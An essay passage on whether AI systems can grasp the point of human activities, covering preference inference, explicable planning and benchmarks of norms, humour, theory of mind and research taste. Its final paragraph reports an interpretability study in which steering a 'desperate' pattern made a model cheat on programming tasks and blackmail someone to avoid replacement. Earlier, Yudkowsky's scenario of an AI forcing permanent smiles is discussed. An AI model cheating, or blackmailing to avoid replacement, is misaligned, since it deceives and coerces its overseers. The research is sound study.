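Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued against shapelessness in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). In their example, we learn that someone broke a promise and judge that she acted wrongly. Then we learn that she had to break it to save a life, and we change our minds. If we then learn that many more people died as a result, we return to our first judgement. Each time, information we can state in descriptive terms changes our verdict.

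*Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu 2012) explains that Jackson, Pettit and Smith's main argument is about how we learn. We learn the word "cruel" from a limited number of examples, then apply it to new cases and largely agree with one another. They think the best explanation is that the examples share a pattern we have grasped, though it may be enormously complex. The pattern may also be disjunctive. Games, for example, may have no single feature in common, but every game might have at least one of several features. If cruel acts were just "a mess" in every other respect, it would be incredible that we apply the same word to them so consistently.

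If they are right, a machine could in principle learn the pattern without sharing our evaluative outlook. Tsu is not convinced, and gives several replies:

- Jay Garfield objected that a pattern would have to be short and clear for people to learn it, yet nobody has managed to state one.
- Eleanor Rosch's experiments suggest that we learn the features of typical examples, not features that all examples share. People take longer to recognise a penguin as a bird than a robin.
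- John Horty's work suggests that we learn rules with exceptions. Told that Tweety is a bird, we infer that Tweety flies, and we withdraw the inference if we learn that Tweety is a penguin.
- A follower of McDowell could say that what unites the cases is our response to them. In Tsu's example, an elderly man puts on a colourful costume and dances for his even older parents. A Chinese onlooker sees filial piety. A foreigner might watch several such dances, notice everything they have in common, and still have no idea why anyone would call them pious.

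Trained networks have weakened Garfield's objection. A network can learn to recognise handwriting even though nobody can state the rule it follows, so a finite learner can pick up a pattern that isn't short or clear. The points about typical examples and exceptions count against the idea that all cruel acts share a feature, but they aren't reasons to expect a machine to have trouble, since it can learn what is typical and when to make exceptions.

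The reply on McDowell's behalf is harder to dismiss, but it only moves the pattern from the acts to people's responses to them. A system that learned how Chinese families respond to such acts, and what they say about them, could come to recognise a new act of filial piety even if the acts had nothing else in common. For the same reason, an LLM's success with the word "cruel" would not show that McDowell was wrong, because the LLM learns from text that already contains people's evaluations, not from neutral descriptions. To test McDowell's idea, researchers would have to train a system on descriptions with every evaluative word removed and see whether it could still pick out the cruel acts. But the capacity claim is false if the machine can learn the pattern from either neutral descriptions or people's evaluations.

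### Different patterns that fit the same examples

A pattern is not enough for learning, because any set of examples fits many patterns. Wittgenstein's pupil, told to keep adding 2, wrote 1004 after 1000. Suppose we describe remarks to a dying man by whether the remark is true, whether he asked for it, and whether anyone else is listening. These three yes-or-no features give 2³ = 8 possible kinds of remark. A concept of tact sorts each kind as tactful or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible concepts. If a learner sees correctly labelled examples of five kinds, three kinds remain, and 2³ = 8 concepts still fit the examples. For each remaining kind, four of these concepts count it as tactful and four don't.

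So the examples alone give the learner no reason to go on in one way rather than another. It must already have an inductive bias, a disposition to prefer some concepts, perhaps because they are simpler or resemble others it has learned. Children probably extend "tactful" much as their parents do partly because they have similar needs and feelings. This is close to what McDowell meant when he quoted Stanley Cavell on our shared sense of humour, significance and outrage. Jackson, Pettit and Smith are therefore right that a learner needs a pattern, but the learner's own interests can help determine which pattern it finds, as McDowell argued.

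In *Magical Categories*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk, treated this as a serious danger. He was criticising Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to train simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and then to make human happiness, as those machines recognise it, the basic goal of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky objected that a powerful AI might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that such an intelligent machine would not be fooled by them. But Yudkowsky's point was that the machine could count them as happiness without being mistaken about its examples. If its training data consists of smiles labelled "yes", and frowns, cats and boats labelled "no", a concept that includes molecular smiley faces fits the data just as well as one that excludes them, which we would choose because we know what we wanted the concept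 for.

More examples would help, but they could not cover every case. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 such images, and vastly more ways of sorting them. New technology also creates cases that the old examples could not have settled. Yudkowsky mentions Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support became the subject of a long dispute. No set of pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could teach a machine whether ending her life support would be murder, because the ancient Greeks never faced such a case.

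Yudkowsky's argument is sound for a machine that learns only from labelled pictures. LLMs also learn from what people say about why they apply a word and what they want it for, including arguments about Schiavo. A current LLM can easily explain why Hibbard would not have wanted a galaxy full of smiley faces, though it may have learned the explanation from Yudkowsky's essay. Where people have not yet decided how to extend a concept, there may be no right answer for the machine to learn. It would have to help work one out, and we would learn more from its reasons than from its verdict.

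Yudkowsky also argued that understanding the concept of a smile would not be enough. An AI that could identify exactly which expressions Hibbard would call smiles might still wire people's faces into permanent smiles, if smiles were all it pursued. The problem is the AI's goal, because it could do this even if it understood perfectly well why people value smiling.

### From behaviour to reasons

A machine might try to learn people's reasons by watching what they do, but a log of the aunt's visits to her dying friend might not reveal why she goes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) make this point mathematically precise in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries to infer what people want from their behaviour. They describe a person with three mathematical objects. A policy states what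 she does in each situation. A reward function scores each action in each situation from −1 to 1 by how much she wants to take it. A planner turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all her rationality, irrationality and biases.

The machine observes only the policy and has to infer the planner and the reward function from it. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce the observed policy whatever the rewards are. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

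Suppose that the aunt can either visit her friend or stay at home, and that she visits. Here are three explanations of her choice:

| How she chooses | Reward for visiting | Reward for staying at home | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Visits |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Visits |
| Indifferent: visits whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Visits |

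In the first row, she wants to go and does what she wants. In the second, we reverse the reward function, so she hates going but always does what she hates most. In the third, she doesn't care either way and simply goes. Watching her for longer would not show which explanation is right. If she stays at home whenever he has a fever, we can change the rewards for those days, and all three explanations will fit again. Armstrong and Mindermann even assume that the machine already has her whole policy, and so could predict everything she does.

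The difference matters to anyone who wants to help her. If she wants to visit, a helper should drive her to the hospital. If she hates visiting and can't stop herself, the helper should give her a reason to stay at home. If the helper acts on the wrong explanation, she scores one point less, getting 0 instead of 1 or −1 instead of 0. If the helper tossed a coin, she would lose half a point on average, whichever explanation was right. According to an earlier theorem that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, a helper who knows nothing about the true reward function can't guarantee a loss smaller than half the greatest possible loss.

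Scientists often choose between competing explanations by preferring the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that specifies a planner and a reward function needs hardly any extra code to produce the policy. Given the policy, a few more lines can build an indifferent planner that always follows it, or a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. These empty explanations are therefore about as short as any explanation can be. The anti-rational explanation is also about as short as the rational one, since it only adds two minus signs.

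The true explanation of a human being is probably longer than the empty ones, because people's biases are systematic but messy. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to get such details right. Armstrong and Mindermann don't prove that the true explanation is more complex, and their results depend on using a reasonable programming language. Even so, the minus signs show that we cannot use simplicity to determine whether the aunt loves her visits or hates them.

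In practice, researchers often assume that people usually choose what they want but sometimes make mistakes. In a common version, the probability of an action is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value. If visiting is worth 1 and staying at home 0, the aunt visits with probability *e*/(*e* + 1), or about 73%. A machine using this assumption would correctly infer from frequent visits that she wants to go. But the assumption fails when people make the same mistake repeatedly. If a chess player falls into the same trap every week, the machine will wrongly infer that he wants to lose his queen.

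Armstrong and Mindermann write that current methods of this kind can't establish a reasonable reward function for a human, "no matter how powerful they become". This is narrower than the capacity claim because it applies only to systems that learn from behaviour without making assumptions about how people choose. People couldn't work out what others want without such assumptions either. Yet we constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and we often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions we did not get from observation alone, which they call normative assumptions.

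One of them may be Anscombe's idea that people see something good in what they want. The anti-rational explanation describes a woman who sees nothing good in her visits and unerringly chooses what she hates. That is even stranger than wanting a saucer of mud, and nobody would accept it without further explanation. We reject it because it makes no sense of her as a person, even though it fits the evidence perfectly.

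### What people's explanations add

Asking the aunt why she visits can't by itself show which of the three explanations is right. She says that nobody should have to die alone. But her answer is also an action, so in Armstrong and Mindermann's framework we can add it to her policy, and all three explanations will still fit. If she is indifferent, she might say this as automatically as she gets on the bus. If she is anti-rational, she might want to tell us how much she hates the hospital and therefore say the opposite. Her answer is evidence of her reasons only if we assume that she generally means what she says and has some idea of what she wants.

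Armstrong and Mindermann give reasons to be cautious about how well people know themselves. Even the order of the questions can change what people say about their own values. In one study, researchers argued with participants about which answer to a decision problem was rational, and some changed their minds. In another, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. If the aunt would have described herself differently when her niece asked about duty before friendship, we can't simply take her account as true.

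These findings show that people's explanations are unreliable in detail, but they don't suggest that people who say they want to comfort their friends really want to avoid them. If we make the modest assumption that people are usually sincere and know roughly what they want, one sentence from the aunt rules out both the anti-rational and the indifferent explanation, which a lifetime of watching her could not do. We may still not know how much she goes out of duty and how much out of love, and she may be unsure herself.

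LLMs seem to acquire this assumption from their training data. People write constantly about one another's motives, and almost nobody writes that a woman visits a dying friend because she hates it and always does what she hates. A system that learns to predict such writing has to learn which explanations people find natural. It has then learned only how people interpret one another, not whether they are right. But the niece is in much the same position, since she could check her aunt's motives only against more words and behaviour.

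None of this conflicts with the theorem. Developers who use people's writing about motives to find out what people want are assuming that the writing is mostly right, which is itself a normative assumption. It seems sensible, but a machine that relies on it will inherit any mistakes that most people make.

### Doing what people expect

Robotics researchers have asked the more practical question of how a machine can act in ways that make sense to the people around it. They call the answer explicable planning. A plan is explicable here if it is close to what a human observer expects the machine to do, which is different from being able to give reasons for an activity. *Balancing Explicability and Explanation in Human-Aware Planning* (2017) defines an explicable plan as one that the robot can carry out to reach its goal and that seems close to optimal to a person, given their own idea of what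 the robot can do.

Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, had a robot minimise the cost of its plan plus the distance between that plan and the one people expect. The textbook *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) also combines cost and distance in a single sum. In a simplified version, the robot chooses the plan with the lowest total of

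cost + *w* × distance,

where the weight *w* is how much it matters to do what people expect.

A robot delivering clean sheets on a hospital ward might have two possible plans. Plan A goes straight through the room where families sit and has a cost of 10. The nurses don't expect the robot to go that way, so the plan's distance from the one they expect is 6. Plan B goes round by the corridor and has a cost of 13, but a distance of only 1.

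| Weight *w* | Total for plan A (10 + 6*w*) | Total for plan B (13 + *w*) | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 13 | A |
| 0.5 | 13 | 13.5 | A |
| 0.6 | 13.6 | 13.6 | Either |
| 1 | 16 | 14 | B |

The totals are equal when 10 + 6*w* = 13 + *w*, which gives *w* = 0.6. Above that weight, the robot goes round because that total is lower.

The difficult part is measuring the distance between the AI's plan and the one people expect. An earlier method, by Yu Zhang and colleagues, learned from people's labels which actions they would find explicable. Kulkarni and colleagues instead built a model of what people expect and compared plans in three ways. The first measure takes the number of different actions the two plans share, divides it by the number that appear in either plan, and subtracts the result from 1. It ignores the order of the actions. For example, a self-driving car might change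 lanes in three small moves and then switch on its indicator, when people expect it to signal first. Both plans contain the same two kinds of action, so the distance is 1 − 2/2 = 0. The second measure compares the situation after each step, so it detects that the indicator is off when it should be on. The third compares how each action makes the next one possible.

To learn how these measures relate to people's judgements, the researchers showed 40 plans for a simulated car to 20 licensed drivers, who marked each action as explicable or not. They then tested the method on 13 new problems with 10 people. On every problem, people found more of the actions explicable in the method's plans than in the most efficient plans, although the method's plans were less efficient in seven cases. The researchers got a similar result with a delivery robot. The most efficient way to deliver a drink and an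 electronic device was to carry them on one tray, where the drink might spill, but people preferred the robot to make two trips.

A robot can also keep its unexpected plan and correct people's expectations, which Tathagata Chakraborti and colleagues call model reconciliation. The delivery robot might tell a nurse that workmen have blocked the corridor, so that she expects the robot to go through the family room. Kulkarni and colleagues regard the two methods as complementary. Explanations take up people's attention, which may be scarce in an emergency, and sometimes the robot can't communicate at all.

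But neither method requires the robot to understand why anyone wants its task done. Kulkarni and colleagues assume that the person already knows the robot's goal, so an explanation only has to show how the robot's actions serve that goal. In Anscombe's terms, the robot can say that it is going through the family room in order to deliver sheets without knowing what is good about clean sheets.

It also doesn't need to know why people have their expectations. The nurses expect it to go round because families in that room may just have had terrible news. A porter who understood this would go straight through if the room were empty, but the robot would keep going round unless someone had included empty rooms in its model of what the nurses expect. A driver who knows what indicators are for might signal by hand if the bulb failed, but a car that has learned when people expect the light to come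 on, but not why, would have no reason to look for a substitute.

A good enough model of people's expectations may well cover empty rooms and broken bulbs, and a machine might have to grasp the point of an activity to build one. But people's expectations can also differ from their standards, since "I expect you to be late" is a prediction and "I expect you to be on time" is a demand. When Kulkarni and colleagues built their model for the car, they asked drivers what it *should* do, so the model partly reflects people's standards. But they define an explicable plan only by what people think the robot will do. They also point out that a machine could deceive people by conforming to mistaken expectations.

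If an earlier robot had gone through the family room every day for a year, the nurses would expect the new one to do the same. Plan A would then be the most efficient plan and the closest to what they expected, so the robot would choose it however much weight it gave to their expectations, even though the families would still want to be left alone.

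## Tests of what AI models grasp about human activities

A robot may always go where nurses expect it to without knowing where they would want it to go. Researchers have tested LLMs on this kind of knowledge and on related abilities, such as getting a joke or working out what someone else believes. Low scores support the capacity claim only if later models keep making the same mistakes, since the claim predicts errors that more training would not fix. High scores count against it only if the test covers the features that machines supposedly can't grasp. Even then, as Chen and colleagues stress, good performance may be evidence of understanding rather than understanding itself.

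### Predicting what people find appropriate

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI models could predict how appropriate Americans consider everyday behaviour, such as laughing at a job interview, crying on a bus or reading in church. The researchers combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 cases. 555 Americans had each rated 50 of these cases from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and GPT-4.5 was asked to estimate the average rating for every case. Its estimates were off by 0.68 points on average, and every participant's ratings were further from the averages than that. In August 2025 the researchers repeated the test with newer models. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closer to the averages than 99.5% of the participants, GPT-5 closer than 99.1%, and Claude Sonnet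 4 closer than 98.0%.

This comparison favors the models because the people had a different task. They gave their own ratings, while the models predicted the average. A woman who sees nothing wrong with kissing at the movies might rate it 9, knowing that most people would rate it lower. The average was 4.57, so her rating would count as an error of more than four points. Strimling and colleagues argue that people who rate appropriateness are mostly reporting what they take the shared norm to be, but they agree that a future study should also ask people to predict the average. For now, the results show that the models can predict American norms very well, but not that they can do so better than Americans.

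Participants rated reading in church as fairly appropriate, at about 6.4 on average, but GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73 and Claude Sonnet 4 gave an even lower estimate. The models may have imagined someone reading a novel, while the participants were thinking of hymns and prayers. All four models also underestimated how appropriate participants found mumbling at the movies, by between two and three points. Mumbling is usually rude, but in a cinema it is the considerate way to talk. A model that had learned that people dislike mumbling, without grasping why, would make this mistake.

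Strimling and colleagues suggest that such errors may show the limits of what anyone can learn from text alone. But newer models did not repeat some of them. GPT-4.5's worst error was to underestimate by 4.7 points how appropriate it is to wave to a friend in one's own room, and none of the newer models was off by much more than one point. GPT-5 rated reading in church too high instead of too low. The mumbling error is a better candidate for a lasting limit, but the prompt told the models to give only a number. Asking them why someone might mumble during a film would be more revealing.

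The raters were also all American. Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, asked six open models to answer a questionnaire about moral values as people from 19 different cultures would. Real people's answers varied a great deal, especially about authority and loyalty. Mistral 7B's answers hardly varied, and culture made no significant difference on 34 of the 36 questions. But for Qwen 2.5 7B, a model of about the same size, culture made a significant difference on all but two questions, so not all LLMs give nearly the same answers for every culture. All six models are weak by present standards.

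Someone who holds the capacity claim can reply that predicting a rating is different from seeing why the behaviour deserves it, just as Raz's John knows the whole bus timetable but is still no judge of bus journeys. No score on this test could answer that objection, because the test doesn't require reasons. The results are evidence against the stronger view that nobody could learn such norms without bodily experience of situations like church services and bus rides.

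### Explaining jokes

In 2023 Jack Hessel and colleagues built three tests from the weekly contest in which readers of *The New Yorker* write captions for a cartoon. Models had to pick the caption that belonged to a cartoon, judge which of two captions was funnier, and explain why a caption was funny. The best models that worked from the pictures scored about 30 percentage points below people at matching captions. The researchers also gave GPT-4 written descriptions of the cartoons instead of the pictures, but judges still preferred an explanation written by a person to GPT-4's more than two-thirds of the time.

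Later work improved on these results. In 2025 Kuan Lok Zhou and colleagues, including the magazine's former cartoon editor Bob Mankoff, improved the descriptions of the cartoons, had a model reason about each joke, and trained it on what readers had found funny. The model then picked the funnier caption 82.4% of the time, compared with 67% for the previous best method, and matched leading human experts. In the same year Reuben Narad and colleagues released HumorBench, a test of whether models' explanations of about 300 captions mention the elements that experts consider essential to the joke. Models whose extra training in reasoning had covered only science and mathematics also did well on it, which suggests that getting a joke takes some of the same abilities as solving an equation.

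These models probably don't find the jokes they explain funny, but that supports the capacity claim only if one has to be amused to see why something is amusing. People sometimes explain jokes that they have long since stopped laughing at. A better objection to the evidence is that Zhou's model had learned what people laugh at from thousands of readers' votes. The capacity claim would be harder to defend if a model could predict which joke would amuse an audience it knew only from a description, such as the night staff of a particular ward.

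### What people believe and what they will do

Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs, wants and feelings to others "theory of mind". In a classic test, someone puts an object in one container, another person moves it while she is away, and participants predict where she will look for it. Adults who know where the object really is tend to let this influence their answer. One study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found no such influence on GPT-5, which gave a probability of about 100% to the container where the first person had left the object. The older GPT-4o was much less consistent.

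Such tests only cover what someone believes. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) also tested whether models could use that belief to predict and judge what the person does. In one of its 1,147 very short stories, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The researchers asked whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report them, and whether paying was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the 21 models, including GPT-5, which the researchers added later.

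| Model | Does the person know? | What will she do? | Was that reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

In the last column, GPT-4o scored far below chance because it usually called Mary unreasonable for buying the chips, even though it correctly answered that she couldn't see the mould. Gu and colleagues tried other wordings of the question on three models, and no model got more than 30% right with any of them. In another story, Emily's neighbour sees her carrying a toolbox that has a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o predicted that he would keep his distance and call animal control. Even when the researchers told it to think step by step, it wrote that his main concern would be safety and did not mention that he didn't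 know about the snake. People who answered questions about 50 of the stories were much more consistent.

Mary's conduct is explicable in light of how things look to her, but the models judged it by how things were. These failures are weaker evidence for the capacity claim than they seem, because the models did much better with a hint. When the researchers reminded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of its own answer about what Mary knew, its score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on what she would do, and from 24.9% to 84.1% on whether it was reasonable. When they also told it to think carefully about what each person was aware of, it averaged 97.1% across all three questions. The model could use the fact that Mary didn't know about the mould, but without a hint it often failed to identify that fact as relevant, which is the kind of problem Dreyfus described.

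Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, asked whether models lack an ability in such cases or have it but don't use it. They tested three small open models. One, Llama-3.1-8B, correctly predicted what people would do in only 28.9% of the SimpleToM stories, but a reminder about what the person knew raised this to 63.2%. Showing it solved examples had a similar effect on its predictions but lowered its accuracy in judging what was reasonable from 26.2% to 14.0%. Saxena and colleagues conclude that ordinary tests understate what these models can do. They leave open whether the remaining errors reflect something the models lack, since a different kind of help might remove those too.

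*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can predict what people will say from what they think and feel. It uses real conversations in which one person was counselling, comforting or trying to persuade another. Models were given a profile of one person's beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions, knowledge and trust at one point in a conversation, without the conversation itself, and had to choose which of four continuations fitted it. Most of the 14 models scored around 25% or lower, which is no better than guessing, although most could identify the mental states from the conversation at least 80% of the time. An expert answered all 20 items in a sample correctly. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 83%, so the difficulty is not common to all LLMs. When the researchers gave its reasoning to weaker models, some improved by as much as 76 points.

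Newer models still fail at some questions about beliefs. Researchers have often asked questions such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. If all four watched someone move the cake, this is much easier than it sounds, because the answer is wherever the cake went. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses stories in which each layer of belief depends on a different event. GPT-6 Sol answered 92.0% of questions correctly when they asked what one person believes, but 32.5% when there were four layers. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 69.5% to 16.0%. People got 6.7% of the four-layer questions right, although they had to answer without rereading the stories. Nobody needs this skill to understand why the aunt visits her dying friend, so these results are little evidence about the capacity claim.

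A defender of the claim can fairly say that Mary's case is different. If a friend had to be reminded every time that people can't see through the lid of a can, we would doubt that he understood other people at all. This would become a strong argument if new generations of models kept recognizing what Mary believes but failing to judge her fairly. So far, this failure looks more like a weakness that varies between models. DeepSeek-R1 judged her fairly four times as often as GPT-4o did, even though neither had a life of its own to draw on.

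### Recognising empathy

Kellogg Insight's *Can AI Help Humans with Empathy?* (2026) describes a study by Aakriti Kumar, Matthew Groh and colleagues that tested whether models recognise empathic replies. The researchers collected 200 written conversations in which one person shared a problem and another offered support. Three experts, hundreds of untrained people and three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) rated the conversations on questions such as whether the supporter had encouraged the other person to say more or had shown understanding. There is no objective answer to how much empathy a message contains, so the researchers measured how well the raters agreed. The models were nearly as reliable as the experts and far more reliable than the untrained raters.

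The researchers used four sets of questions, and on some of them the experts often disagreed. The models were less reliable on those too, which suggests that they had learned the standards experts share. If they had learned a simpler rule, such as that longer or gentler messages are more empathic, they could have applied it just as consistently to all the questions. The three models tested are well behind the current ones.

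This result doesn't test Bailey's view that only someone who feels some of another person's emotion can directly grasp why it makes sense. The models were judging replies, and a reply can seem understanding even when its writer doesn't understand. When Ava says she is leaving her job because it has become dull, a supporter could follow every rule for encouraging her to say more without understanding what twenty dull years were like. But the result does count against the capacity claim if that claim means that models can't tell a reply that addresses Ava's concern from one that misses it. A harder test would use replies that follow all the rules but miss the point, such as a warm, well-phrased answer about lost income when Ava was talking about making no difference in the world.

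### Defining a concept and applying it

A model that has read thousands of definitions could recite one without being able to use it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Marina Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this makes many tests misleading. Exams work for people because those who misunderstand a concept tend to do so in familiar ways, which a few well-chosen questions will catch. For example, someone who can say exactly what a haiku is can nearly always recognise one. If models misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't, they might pass the same exams without understanding the concepts. The researchers call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

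In the paper's main example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when asked to fill a gap in an ABAB poem, it chose a word that didn't rhyme. Asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly said no.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94% of the time. The researchers then tested how well the models used the concepts they had defined correctly. The average failure rate was 0.55 for deciding whether something was an example of a concept, on a scale where 1 means no better than chance, and 0.40 for both writing and editing examples. Some models also rejected examples they had written themselves.

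The capacity claim predicts failures like these, and they show that a good explanation from a model is weaker evidence of understanding than the same explanation from a person. But the models failed with game theory as well as with poems, so the problem isn't specific to human goods. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and one that can check its work before answering would probably notice that its word didn't rhyme. Nobody in this dispute thinks rhyme schemes are beyond machines, so a more relevant test would have models define "tactful" and then judge whether remarks made at a bedside are tactful. The capacity claim would gain real support if newer models applied "tactful" much less reliably than terms from game theory, despite defining both equally well.

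### Stated values and chosen actions

People also say one thing and do another, so a model that does this has not necessarily failed to understand. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared what models and people say they value with what they choose. They took 3,000 Reddit posts about dilemmas at work or at home and had two models write possible responses, each expressing one of ten basic values, such as security, achievement or benevolence. Ten models and 47 Americans chose among these responses and filled in a standard questionnaire about their values.

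For each participant, the researchers measured how much each value mattered in the questionnaire and how often the participant's choices in the dilemmas favored it. The correlation between the two averaged 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. If a correlation this weak showed that the models didn't understand the values they claimed, it would show the same about most people.

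The models also differed from people in how closely they agreed with one another. In the dilemmas, all ten models, whether from American or Chinese companies, favoured almost exactly the same values, with correlations of 0.99 or more between every pair. Correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Part of this difference is due to chance, because each person answered only about 110 questions, whereas most of the models answered all 15,000. Someone who would choose a given value 10% of the time in the long run could easily choose it 7% or 13% of the time over 110 questions. But chance alone is unlikely to produce correlations as low as −0.79. The models' preferences also had a correlation of 0.99 with the average preferences of all the people.

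Someone who holds the participation claim might see this as support, because a person's choices reflect her own history and what she happens to care about, while each model chose like an average of everyone. It is harder to see how the finding supports the capacity claim. When the researchers named a value and asked four of the models which response expressed it, the models were right 88.7% of the time. They did slightly worse when asked to answer as someone who strongly held that value, and the largest drop, for Gemini 2.5 Pro on achievement, was 6.6 percentage points. Huang and colleagues call this resistance to role-play. A more ordinary explanation is that someone who cares a lot about achievement may still sometimes choose to go home to her family, so an answer scored as wrong isn't always a mistake.

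### Choosing which experiment to run

Scientists often say that good researchers have taste, meaning they can tell which questions and experiments are worth pursuing before anyone knows the results. Taste seems to depend on grasping the point of a practice, if any part of science does. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured one part of taste, the ability to choose experiments and learn from them once someone else has set the problem.

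Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight open-ended problems in AI research, on topics such as choosing training data for a language model or predicting what people prefer. The model under test described each experiment in words, and a separate model wrote the code, ran it and reported back, so programming skill did not affect the result. Twenty-four experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, attempted the problems under the same conditions, with at least two experts on each. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one advanced chip. Jaffe and Sherburn then compared how much computing the model and the best expert on each problem needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed all 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached after 20, the model was twice as efficient.

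Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but entirely above 1. The model refused to attempt one of the eight problems. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

Opus 5.5's results on TasteVal may not show that it grasps the point of research, because a score decides who did better, as in chess, and a model might win without having the internal goods of research. The researchers had already decided that the problems were worth solving and what would count as progress. To see how much this mattered, they hid the scoring method on four of the problems. Opus 5.0, an earlier model, was then about half as efficient, although with only four problems this could have been chance. In nearly every run it made up its own test of its progress,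 often by finding public data that resembled what it guessed the hidden test would contain. A system that only knew how to raise a given score could not have done this, because inventing a sensible test required working out what the task was for.

In other respects the models fell short of good scientific practice. The best human researchers began by measuring how much their results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether the result was due to chance. The models also never tried an idea with an entirely new component in any of the 540 solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify, but neither did the experts.

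The evidence is weaker when models also have to choose the question. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, gave six models seven recent papers on language processing and asked them to propose five small experiments for each paper and rank them. Other models then ran all the experiments and judged the results. They judged 194 of the 415 proposals to be sound, valuable and new. But the models that proposed the experiments weren't clearly able to tell which of their ideas were best. The experiment a model ranked first was the most valuable more often than a random pick would have been, but Kanke found no evidence that it was a better choice than the one the model had written down first. Only 5% of the proposals opened up a new direction. Since the judges were also models, experienced scientists might have disagreed with them.

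Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, in which a model has to say which proposal experienced researchers would prefer. According to Kanke, models have done little better than chance on it. Experienced scientists often disagree with one another, and Anthropic estimates that another researcher would agree with the official answers 77% of the time.

Choosing experiments well is therefore good evidence that a model grasps how research works, and weaker evidence that it sees why a question is worth asking. Someone who accepts the capacity claim can still say that people decide which questions are interesting and models only find efficient ways to answer them. That position would be hard to defend if models regularly picked questions that scientists had overlooked but agreed were important once they saw the results. It is also an odd position to fall back on,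 because research taste was supposed to be a tacit judgement that people acquire only through years of apprenticeship, and models now have a good deal of it.

### Looking inside the models

All of these tests infer what a model grasps from its answers. Interpretability researchers instead study the activity inside a model and change it to see whether the model's behaviour changes. This can help show whether a model works more like the formula in EQUATION or the table in LOOK-UP.

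Some of this work concerns other people's beliefs. In 2024 Wentao Zhu and colleagues found that they could tell from a model's internal activity whether a story character's belief was true or false, separately from what was actually the case. When they altered this activity, the model's answers about the character's beliefs changed substantially. Nikhil Prakash and colleagues later traced how a Llama model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) keeps track of two characters who each fill a container with a drink, sometimes without seeing what the other has done. The model tags each character, container and drink, and uses the tags to look up the right drink when asked what a character believes. The researchers could change the model's answer as their account predicted by transferring these tags from one story to another. You et al. also found that when models wrongly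 answered a question about several layers of belief, they had often retrieved the evidence for a question with fewer layers.

Emotions seem to have similar representations. In *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Anthropic researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, and identified a pattern of activity for each one. They then gave it messages from a user who had taken a common painkiller, and raised the dose towards a dangerous level. The pattern for "afraid" grew stronger and the pattern for "calm" grew weaker, although only the number in the message had changed. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern made the model more likely to cheat on programming tasks that it couldn't solve honestly, and to blackmail someone in a test where it was about to be replaced. Strengthening "calm" had the opposite effect.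 The researchers did not conclude that the model feels anything.

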